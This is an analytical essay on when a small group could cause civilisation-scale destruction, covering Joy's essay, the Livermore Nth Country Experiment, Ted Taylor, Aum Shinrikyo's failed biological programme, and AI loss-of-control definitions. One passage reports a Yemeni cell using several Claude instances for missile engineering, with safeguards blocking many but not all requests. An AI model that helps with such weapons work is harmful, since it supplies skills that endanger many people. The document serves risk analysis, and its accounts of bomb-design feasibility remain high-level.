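# When could a small group destroy civilisation? How capability thresholds are identified and why they are hard to define

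## What a threshold for small-group destruction has to specify

In research on catastrophic risk, small-group destruction means harm on the scale of a great war, or worse, that one person or a few people cause without the resources of a state. No small group has done this, but many analysts expect that technology will one day make it possible. Some have tried to define a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the danger begins or at which governments and companies should take stronger precautions. A usable threshold would let people prepare before anyone acts. Writers have proposed several, but they disagree about most of what a threshold should specify, including how many deaths count as destruction on this scale.

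*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was an early and influential statement of the fear. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that twentieth-century weapons had kept mass destruction in the hands of states, because nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to be large undertakings. According to Joy, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove those obstacles, because their users would need neither big facilities nor scarce materials. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the organisms or machines they made could also copy themselves and keep multiplying after their maker had stopped work. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned that it would empower "extreme individuals".

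Joy's threshold is incomplete because it specifies the inputs (knowledge and little else) but not the size of the group, the number of dead or the year. The essay gives dates only for particular technologies. Joy thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but none had come by 2020. The biological part of the argument has held up better. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, judges that advances in biology are reducing the cost, expertise and equipment needed to produce dangerous agents, and that this could in future bring globally catastrophic capabilities within reach of small groups.

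The political scientist Daniel Deudney describes the trend as a falling ratio of killers to killed. Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, illustrates this in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Three people release ten million tiny armed drones over a city, and one drone in ten kills someone, leaving a million dead. Russell points out that millions of guns would be no use to the same three people, since each gun needs someone to fire it.

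The ratio can't mark a threshold without a death toll, because one gunman who kills ten people has the same ratio as an army of 100,000 that kills a million. It also depends on who counts as a killer. Russell's three people rely on a manufacturer that can make millions of drones, but the ratio leaves out everyone who works in the factory.

### The falling-IQ rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, half-jokingly proposed that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The rule is called Moore's Law of Mad Science, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2015), were already arguing about it on 1 October 2015. Yudkowsky has since claimed the rule in writing as his own, with "the Earth"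 in place of "the world".

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter that Yudkowsky wrote in 2006, makes a related but more sober claim. It argues that the better the computing hardware, the less its users have to understand to build an AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an enormous amount of trial and error. In this account, the minimum understanding required falls because hardware improves.

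The joke version has no such cause, only a slope. If M₀ is the minimum IQ today and t the number of years from now, the minimum at that time is

M(t) = M₀ − t / 1.5

and the formula gives no date until someone supplies M₀. Yudkowsky has made this point: even a guarantee that the rule was exactly true would not tell anyone when the world would end, because nobody knows the present minimum. The gap is a large one. Two people who accept the rule but put today's minimum at 160 and at 190 will disagree by 45 years about when it reaches any given level.

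Suppose the minimum IQ were 160. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 32,000 scores higher, or some 260,000 people worldwide, if scores still follow a bell curve that far from the mean. After twenty-two and a half years the minimum would be 145, and about eleven million people would score above it. The joke's serious point is that a steady fall of one point at a time multiplies the number of people who are clever enough by more than forty. But those people would also need things other than cleverness, which this count leaves out.

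Schneier's readers objected at once, and several of their objections are sound, though the comments are not evidence about the danger itself. One reader expected to find enough information online to design a nuclear bomb but had no hope of getting the materials. Another thought that money and hired talent mattered more than the founder's intelligence, since a person of modest ability could hire specialists for each part of a plan. A third observed that heads of state with nuclear arsenals already have this power, whatever their IQ. Others argued that the same technologies also strengthen the far larger number of people who would try to stop an attack. One of them noted that IQ is not a fixed measure, because scores have risen by about three points a decade.

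A short forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, considers how the rule could be repaired. It replaces the joke's figures with unknowns, a drop of x points every y years, and says that x and y have almost certainly changed since experimental science began. It tentatively suggests that they depend mostly on economic growth, and leaves open whether population size also matters. Nobody has measured x or y, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a definition of "destroy the world".

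### The parts of a complete threshold

A complete threshold states that a group of at most N people, with a specified level of training, budget, materials and time, can cause at least harm H with probability at least p against defences D. The date of the threshold is the first year in which this statement is true.

The group is hard to define. If five conspirators hire forty specialists who do not know what they are working on, the group might number five or forty-five. Training matters as much as headcount, because five experienced virologists may reach the threshold decades before five people with no background in biology. A threshold of ability can also be crossed without anyone acting on it, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects groups that want a global catastrophe to be rare.

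Budget, materials, time and skill can substitute for one another. Money can buy expertise, and a group with ten years can recover from mistakes that a group with ten weeks could not. So a minimum for any one of them, or for IQ, holds only while the others stay fixed.

A threshold has to specify a probability of success, because "could" covers both a plan with a one-in-a-million chance and a plan with even odds. Low odds may still be alarming if many groups try. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

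A threshold has to specify defences because an attack that would devastate an unprepared world may fail in one that detects it early. Defences also change from year to year, and Torres allows that defensive technology may advance faster than offensive technology. In that case, a group could become more capable every year and still never reach the threshold.

Russell's drones can illustrate how much each blank affects the date when the threshold is crossed. Here we set the threshold at a million deaths caused by three people, and assume they cross it this year with ten million drones, one in ten of which kills someone. We also assume, only for the arithmetic, that the number of drones three people can obtain and launch doubles every two years. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

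| Change | Drones needed | Delay in crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | None |
| One drone in twenty finds a victim | 20 million | 2 years |
| Defences stop nine drones in ten | 100 million | About 6½ years |
| The harm required is 10 million deaths | 100 million | About 6½ years |
| The harm required is a tenth of humanity | More than 8 billion | About 19 years |

The first row and the last two describe the same three people, but the date shifts by up to two decades because the definition of harm changes.

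The example also overstates what weapons that kill one victim at a time can do. Killing ten times as many people with drones takes ten times the equipment. If a weapon copies itself, more deaths need not take more effort from the group, and whether the toll rises from a million to a hundred million may depend mainly on how well the rest of the world responds. This is why Joy put so much weight on self-replication, and why later work on small groups so often deals with biology.

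### Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

Writers differ most on how much harm the threshold should specify. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, though the term generally covers events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Two numerical limits are in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that a disaster would qualify if it killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion dollars in damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, sets the limit at 10 per cent of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people.

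The higher limit is over eighty times the lower, and real events fall between them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, with estimates ranging from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, which makes it a global catastrophe by the lower limit but not by the higher. Bostrom later used a still stricter measure, 15 per cent of the world's people, for the devastation of civilisation, while laws on advanced AI start from far smaller casualty figures. Two analysts can therefore agree on what a small group could do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

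Existential risk has a more settled definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Bostrom: a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of its potential for a good future. The definition includes no death toll, and adding one would not work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all lasting influence over their future. Disempowerment could happen while everyone stayed alive and prosperous, and a disaster that killed billions would fall outside the definition if the survivors recovered. Whether an event qualifies depends on whether the loss is permanent, which nobody could determine on the day of an attack.

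Researchers studying loss of control of AI systems have met the same difficulty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement on what the term covers or on whether the loss must be irreversible. They warn that the lack of a definition encourages false alarms over lesser events and makes real early warnings harder to recognise. They propose grading events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They set the lowest boundary at an economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events. They describe the top of the scale in words, as maximally severe and permanent harm that results in human extinction.

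Causing extinction would be far harder for a small group than mass killing. An attack that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 80 million people alive, and one that killed 99.9 per cent would leave more than 8 million. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of places where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Efforts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fail.

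By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics that came with European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but that population did not die out. One modelling team estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, yet ÓhÉigeartaigh considers such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly. The danger would be that it left the survivors much less able to respond to later disasters.

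Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to extinction into several steps: an initial harm, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and the failure of survival or recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. A demonstration that five people could start a deadly epidemic would support the first step but provide very little evidence for the last.

Estimates for the whole path are correspondingly far apart. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, judged human extinction caused primarily by an engineered biological agent to be extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. Neither estimate is specific to small groups, since states can build such agents too.

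## The home-made atomic bomb: early tests of what a few people could do

People have feared small groups with atomic bombs for almost as long as the bomb has existed. In 1946 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, said that three or four men could destroy New York if they smuggled in the parts of a bomb. He was describing men who already had the parts. Over the next four decades, physicists tested or estimated several times whether a few people could make a bomb by themselves.

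An early test took place in Pennsylvania soon after the war. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a group of physicists worked through the published research on fission and the official history of the bomb project, which the US government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. By design, none of them was an expert in the topics they took on.

### The Nth Country Experiment

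By the early 1960s American officials worried mainly about more countries getting nuclear weapons. France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts began to discuss the "Nth country problem", since nobody knew how many more would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible bomb with modest effort and no secret information.

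Much of the public record comes from the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), edited by a veteran weapon designer at the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published it with other declassified papers. Government reviewers cut nearly all the technical content, but the rules, the timetable and some of the criticism survive.

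The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and added a third, Robert Selden, in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden, whose thesis was about liquid helium, knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. But when someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and pointed out that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

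The physicists could read anything unclassified, which gave them two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Unlike the wartime designers, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They could ask for calculations and experiments from a committee of senior staff, which stood in for the support teams that a real country would have. Requests and replies had to be in writing because a facial expression might have given something away. They kept a record of every possible leak, including a colleague's paperweight that had set them speculating.

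The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Towards the end of 1965 the physicists thought they could finish in "a month or two", but they did not complete the draft of their final report until December 1966. They worked mostly part-time, for a total of about three person-years. The minimum may be lower. The team chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and believed they could have submitted the simpler design much sooner. Two of the laboratory's experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked in their critique that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

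Eby and Germain checked the design with computer programs that the three designers had lacked. Their figures differed from the designers', and they thought the three were too confident in their predicted yield. The overall verdict was still favourable. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the bomb, if anyone had built it, "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials, including the CIA and the State Department, in the style of a television news programme.

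The last of the operating rules required the physicists to assume that they could have any material in any shape. Its stated purpose was to remove "fabrication and procurement problems" from the experiment. The laboratory was therefore testing whether three people could design a bomb, and their success doesn't show whether they could have obtained one.

An appendix estimates the cost of what the rule left out. A typical estimate was 60 million dollars for the reactor and the processing plants, plus running costs of about 10 million dollars a year, including pay for several hundred people. Most of the expense was in producing the plutonium. The design had taken three person-years, and running the plants would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour every year. This was feasible for a small nation, which was the subject of the experiment, but not for a group of three.

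The experiment also did not measure tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. The physicists' report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but no machine shop tried. Frank told officials that after the war many people had believed there was a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He believed most technical people thought it much harder to transfer understanding than to steal a blueprint.

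### Ted Taylor's warning and a student's term paper

Ted Taylor did more than anyone to turn the question of who could build an atomic bomb from one about countries into one about terrorists. He had designed bombs at Los Alamos, including the most powerful fission bomb ever made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Taylor, 79; Atomic Bomb Builder Turned Anti-Nuke Activist*, a post at the Defense Atomic Support Agency in the mid-1960s made him aware of how many weapons were in circulation and of the danger that someone would steal nuclear material. In a private warning from 1966, included in an obituary that the Shostack + Friends Blog's *I am searching for the truth as long as I can* reproduces in part, Taylor judged that in the near future groups with no clear tie to a government were more likely to use a few nuclear explosives covertly than a nation was to use them openly in war.

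The public heard the argument in 1974, when the writer John McPhee published *The Curve of Binding Energy*, a book-length profile of Taylor. Harold Feiveson, who worked with Taylor at Princeton, writes that the book brought nuclear terrorism dramatically to public attention and stressed the urgent need for stronger safeguards (Feiveson (2005), *In Memoriam—Ted Taylor*). Taylor held that a small clandestine group, or even one person, could easily steal nuclear material and build a bomb using information that had long been public. On this view, the only real barrier left was getting the material.

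John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, read McPhee's book for a seminar and decided to test the claim. He reasoned that if a below-average student could design a bomb on paper, almost any intelligent person could. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise the project but would not supply classified information. Phillips handed in the paper in May 1976 and got an A. *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange's column for Princeton's alumni magazine, describes the uproar after the press took up the story. Pakistani officials asked for a copy of the paper, and Phillips refused. Some newspapers implied that he had built a bomb, but he had no plutonium.

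The paper is a much weaker test of design ability than the Livermore experiment. Nobody ran the design through a weapon laboratory's computers, and Dyson later wrote that it was so sketchy that asking whether it would explode was meaningless. He was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had collected the information. Together, the two cases suggest that one person was now enough to gather the knowledge, but there was still little evidence that a lone amateur could produce a working design.

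Taylor also made predictions about timing, which have not held up. In the 1970s he sometimes thought it was already too late to prevent a few home-made bombs, and at other times thought it would be too late in another ten or fifteen years. Half a century later, no terrorist has set one off.

### The assessments of 1977 and 1987

Three senators asked the US Congress's own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, for an assessment. The resulting report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), considered small groups and nations separately. Both estimates assume the builders already have the nuclear material.

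| | Small group | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least one person who can search and understand technical literature in several fields, and one versatile technician | More than a dozen well-trained specialists |
| Money | A fraction of a million dollars | A few tens of millions of dollars |
| Likely result | A crude device that might give a significant yield or fail completely | A reliable device with a predictable yield |

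This comes close to the complete threshold that the previous section described. It specifies a group, a budget and a level of training, which need not include any access to classified literature. The probability is vaguer, because the office saw only "a clear possibility" that a clever and competent group would succeed, which a reader could take to mean one chance in three or one in fifty. The office also warned that a careless or incompetent member might be injured or killed.

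The office was far less alarmed about the material. For the types of power reactor then on the export market, it thought that turning diverted fuel into explosive material would be "extremely difficult, verging on impossible" for such a group. But if industry routinely separated plutonium from used fuel and plutonium became widely traded, the office considered occasional black-market sales plausible. When a small group could build a bomb therefore depended more on governments' energy decisions than on what the group could learn.

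These estimates were not independent of the earlier tests. The office's five-member task force on nuclear weapons included Selden, from the Livermore experiment, and Taylor. Its chairman, J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, later wrote another assessment, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, with Taylor and three colleagues (Mark, Taylor, Eyster and colleagues, 1987). They ruled out sophisticated devices for a "fly-by-night terrorist group" because such devices require resources, facilities and an established place to work for as long as the job takes. They thought a nationally supported programme could provide all this, and they could also imagine a hostile regime training a team for the purpose.

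Taylor's warnings were consistent with the 1987 judgement, because they were about crude weapons and the judgement concerns sophisticated ones. In 1996 he was still writing that terrorists might make crude weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities* makes the same distinction. It says that a bulky, low-yield bomb that a truck could carry would be far easier to make than the compact weapons in American arsenals, though conventional weapons would suit all but the most sophisticated terrorists better. Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call a nuclear attack perhaps one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they see few grounds for confidence that a highly capable group would fail if it got enough material.

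### Knowing a design and having a bomb

No non-state group is believed to have had a nuclear weapon, even though knowledge of how to make one has spread much further since 1976. The usual explanation is that fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear weapon needs, has stayed scarce and under guard. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that states control almost all the weapons, the material and the design expertise. For terrorists to carry out a nuclear attack, a state would have to help them, lose control of its material or collapse.

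A design is thus one part of a capability that also includes getting the material, building the device and delivering it. The physician John Sotos later applied this idea in a mathematical model that counts only people with the full capability.

Some invented figures show how the parts interact. Suppose a group has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the material and a one in ten chance of having a sound design. With both, it has a one in two chance of building a working bomb, and then a one in two chance of delivering it. Its overall chance is one in 40,000. If it were certain to have a sound design, that would rise to one in 4,000, the most that better design knowledge could achieve. If the group were already certain to get the material, the same improvement in design would raise its chance from one in 40 to one in four.

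Livermore's experiment and Phillips's paper were evidence only that a few people might design a workable bomb, not that they could destroy a city. But they showed how much depended on guarding nuclear material, because a group that stole enough of it could no longer be expected to fail for lack of a design. Taylor argued in 1996 that a nation or terrorist group that had secretly prepared everything else might have a deliverable weapon within days, or even hours, of getting the material. Tightening security only after signs of bomb-making appeared could therefore be too late.

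### How far the shortage of material reassures

Governments are partly responsible for the shortage, and they have to maintain it. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, there was a serious risk that non-state groups would get nuclear material, and perhaps whole weapons. The United States spent decades helping Russia secure them. The National Academies committee foresaw no imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, but it warned that such cooperation had weakened, that Russia had gone from partner to opponent, and that the number of groups with a motive was probably growing.

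Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that al-Qaeda still wants weapons of mass destruction and that safe havens, weaker American intelligence and the spread of dual-use technology are lowering the barriers to acquiring them. There is strong evidence that the group wanted nuclear weapons in the past. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment had found no sign that any non-state group had ever sought material for a nuclear explosive, but after the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 the United States uncovered al-Qaeda's contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists. The evidence of al-Qaeda's present capability is weaker. Harmouch cites a June 2025 statement in which a senior figure in the group's Yemeni branch promised an attack bigger than those of 11 September 2001, but this is not evidence that the group has fissile material.

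The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in its latest Nuclear Security Index, published in September 2026, that the risk environment "leaves no room for complacency" (NTI, 2026). Such an index is possible because the bottleneck to building a bomb is physical. Inspectors can count stocks of material and check the locks, so this part of the threshold is easier to track from year to year than the spread of knowledge.

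Even a successful home-made bomb would fall far below most definitions of a civilisational disaster. Taylor estimated that a crude bomb could kill many tens of thousands of people or more in some places. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed more than 200,000, and a small group would have to kill fifty times as many to reach 10 million deaths, the lower limit for a global catastrophe. Each extra bomb would also need its own supply of material, so the group would face the same obstacle each time.

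A single bomb might do more harm by starting a war. The National Academies committee noted that some groups, including the Islamic State, try to provoke retaliation in the hope of a wider conflict. If a terrorist bomb led nuclear states to attack each other, millions of people or more could die, mostly from weapons the states already had. Whether that counts as destruction by a small group depends on whose contribution to include, which is the same problem that Russell's drones raise.

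More seriously, the nuclear record may be a poor guide to other technologies. Nuclear weapons happen to require a rare material that is hard to make and that states can guard. Other weapons need not have a similar obstacle, and Bostrom later imagined a world in which even nuclear weapons lacked one. Organisms can multiply from a small sample, so guarding a stockpile protects much less against biological weapons. The main obstacle to making them may be practical skill, which a group can try to hire or learn.

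## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that had money, scientists and the wish to kill

In the early 1990s a Japanese religious group called Aum Shinrikyo tried to hasten the end of the world with weapons it made itself. It had money, scientists and several years to work. Its nerve gas killed people, but its biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the terrorism scholar Philipp Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive by a non-state group that has come to light. The programme is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether such a group can hire or learn the practical skill it needs.

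Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could prevent. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and eventually that they should cause it. He seems to have adopted this last view after Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

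The group recruited graduates of leading universities, with degrees in subjects such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, though not always sensibly. Members bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for a bomb, and others went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines.

The biological attacks began in 1990. Members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other places, and in 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. The police did not recognise any of the releases as an attack at the time.

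Aum's chemical programme did kill people. On 20 March 1995 the group released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, causing 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries, according to figures quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). That attack and an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed 20 people in total, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the news service GSN. The lower limit for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is about 770,000 times the toll in Tokyo.

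Whether Aum was a small group depends on whom we count. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. The group had about twelve people if we count only those who knew the plan, and up to 10,000 if we count everyone who supported Aum. Even the twelve had the support of an organisation that few conspirators could match.

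### Why the biological programme failed

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led the team, which interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages, writes that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties.

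Danzig attributed much of the difference between the two programmes to practical skill. At the launch of the study he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Aum's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist who knew little about working with bacteria. A count of trained biologists would still have included him, which is a problem for measuring the danger by counting qualified people.

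Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. In the summary that Wittes reprints, Danzig's team explain that the leaders did most of the key work themselves. This kept the programme hidden but cut them off from skills they could have found elsewhere. They also avoided legitimate suppliers of biological samples, apparently because they feared someone would trace a purchase back to them.

Aum's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund weapons programmes, but it gave money and authority to people with poor judgement. GSN adds that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. The group began large-scale production without any evidence that it had a dangerous organism. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* similarly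 blames problems in the group's other projects on fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and a capricious leadership.

Danzig's team call the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", and no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. But fear of the police still set the programme back considerably. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The group expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992.

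Bleek thinks Aum probably never had a dangerous strain. He calls the failure "over determined" because other obstacles would probably have stopped the group even if it had one. Aum would have struggled to grow the strain, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have made few other people ill. A new technology that removed only one of these obstacles would have left the others in place.

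### What the failure shows about other groups

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study biological weapons programmes, are prominent among those who emphasise tacit knowledge. They argue that the necessary skill belongs to experienced people who have worked together, and that a group that has to hide will find it hard to assemble them. Aum fits this account well. It could buy equipment and buildings but not the experience its scientists lacked, and its secrecy kept it from looking for help.

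Others reply that biology has changed since 1995. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes deskilling, in which new tools reduce the education, skill and experience that a task requires, while online courses and second-hand laboratory equipment spread those tools around the world. One example is iGEM, a yearly competition in which hundreds of teams of school and university students engineer organisms. Winning entries now reach a level that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could manage several years earlier. If this is right, Aum's failure with the biology of the early 1990s is weak evidence about what a group could do with today's. But iGEM students work in the open and can ask their supervisors for help, so they are a poor model for a group in hiding.

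Kallenborn and Ackerman report the disagreement among experts without settling it. Some experts think the threat is overblown because difficult technical obstacles remain, especially for non-state groups. Others think the probability of facing such a threat is "approaching certainty". A 2018 National Academies study described several bottlenecks in modifying and creating pathogens, but acknowledged that most, if not all, could eventually be overcome.

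Aum may also simply have been incompetent. Bleek attributes its struggles as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum also persisted through failures before it succeeded with sarin, so Danzig's team regard a failed attempt more as a warning than as a comfort. The case is good evidence that money and degrees were not enough in the early 1990s, but much weaker evidence that a well-run group would have failed.

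Observers at the time would also have struggled to see how close Aum was to succeeding. Even after years of interviews, Danzig's team found gaps and uncertainties in the story. They judged that assessing the group while it was active would have been much harder, and that a correct but partial picture would probably have misled whoever had it.

### An armed group with an AI model

AI might supply some of the expertise that a secretive group cannot recruit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some direct evidence on this in September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

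The case closest to Aum is a cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic does not link to any named organisation. The cell was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile, and it used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Aum's leaders had limited their own access to skilled people to keep their secret. The Yemeni cell could get some skilled help without telling another person, though the company providing the model could still discover what it was doing.

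Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, though not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. They already had the hardware and experience with it before they turned to Claude, so the case shows what AI can add to an existing weapons programme but provides little evidence of whether AI could help a group with no such experience to start one.

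The five biological cases are very different from Aum. All involve working scientists, several of them on state-supported research, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, the model took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses. In another, Anthropic judged that a much weaker model had given mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. Anthropic is concerned that state-linked researchers are using its models for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, but it does not take the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent.

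None of these cases involves an apocalyptic group, which is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic chose the cases from its own service because they were notable. A group that ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers would not appear in Anthropic's records.

### Five deaths and the limits of the record

The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people in 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, though he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, one skilled insider killed people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do despite having millions of dollars.

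Forecasts of far worse attacks have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Terrorists had not carried out an attack on that scale by the time the review appeared, roughly 25 years after Aum was active.

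Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of engineered pandemics, argues that the history of terrorism is a poor guide to the future, although he accepts that it makes the risk look small. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, while a dam failure in 1975 killed at least 25,000 and the Black Death killed at least 75 million. One reason for his view is that creating a catastrophic pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and money. The other is that different people may start to try. Someone who believes the planet would be better off without humans has no use for an attack that kills five people, or even five thousand, because it would cause suffering and achieve nothing. Such a person would wait until an attempt had a decent chance of killing everyone, so would not appear in the history of smaller attacks.

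The argument about motives explains why nobody has yet seen such people, but we would also expect to see none if they barely existed. Aum is a partial counterexample to the argument, because it wanted an apocalypse but did not wait for a weapon that could cause one, and it attacked repeatedly with material that had no effect. The police did not recognise its early releases as attacks when they happened, so a list of known attacks can miss some attempts.

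Even if technology had not changed, the record would be too short to rule out a serious risk. If the chance of a small-group biological attack that killed thousands had been 5 per cent a year since 1995, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no such attack in 31 years. The record fits a negligible risk better, but a government could not safely treat it as proof that the risk is negligible.

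### Who would want to end the world

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask how small a group could be and still end humanity, and how much harm a small group could do at most. Their term "existential terrorism" covers the global collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and they include individuals and unintended harm.

They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or private beliefs. A lone person would currently find this much harder than several people working together, and in most cases every member of such a group would have to share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for such reasons. The group would therefore need an ideology, and few ideologies could lead people to want human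 extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million had the wish to kill. There would be 8,000 such people worldwide. If people formed groups at random, the chance that any one of them had four partners with the same wish would be four one-in-a-million chances multiplied together, or one in 10²⁴. Real groups don't form at random, since shared beliefs bring people together and leaders persuade their followers. Aum's leaders readily drew other senior members into violence, and they isolated or killed dissidents.

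Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of belief that might unite such a group. The first, which they call cathartic utopianism, holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It becomes dangerous when believers think they must do the destroying themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman give Aum as an example. The second, extreme environmentalism, can lead to the view that humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The third, strong negative utilitarianism, is a moral theory that puts reducing suffering above everything else, and could imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this theory.

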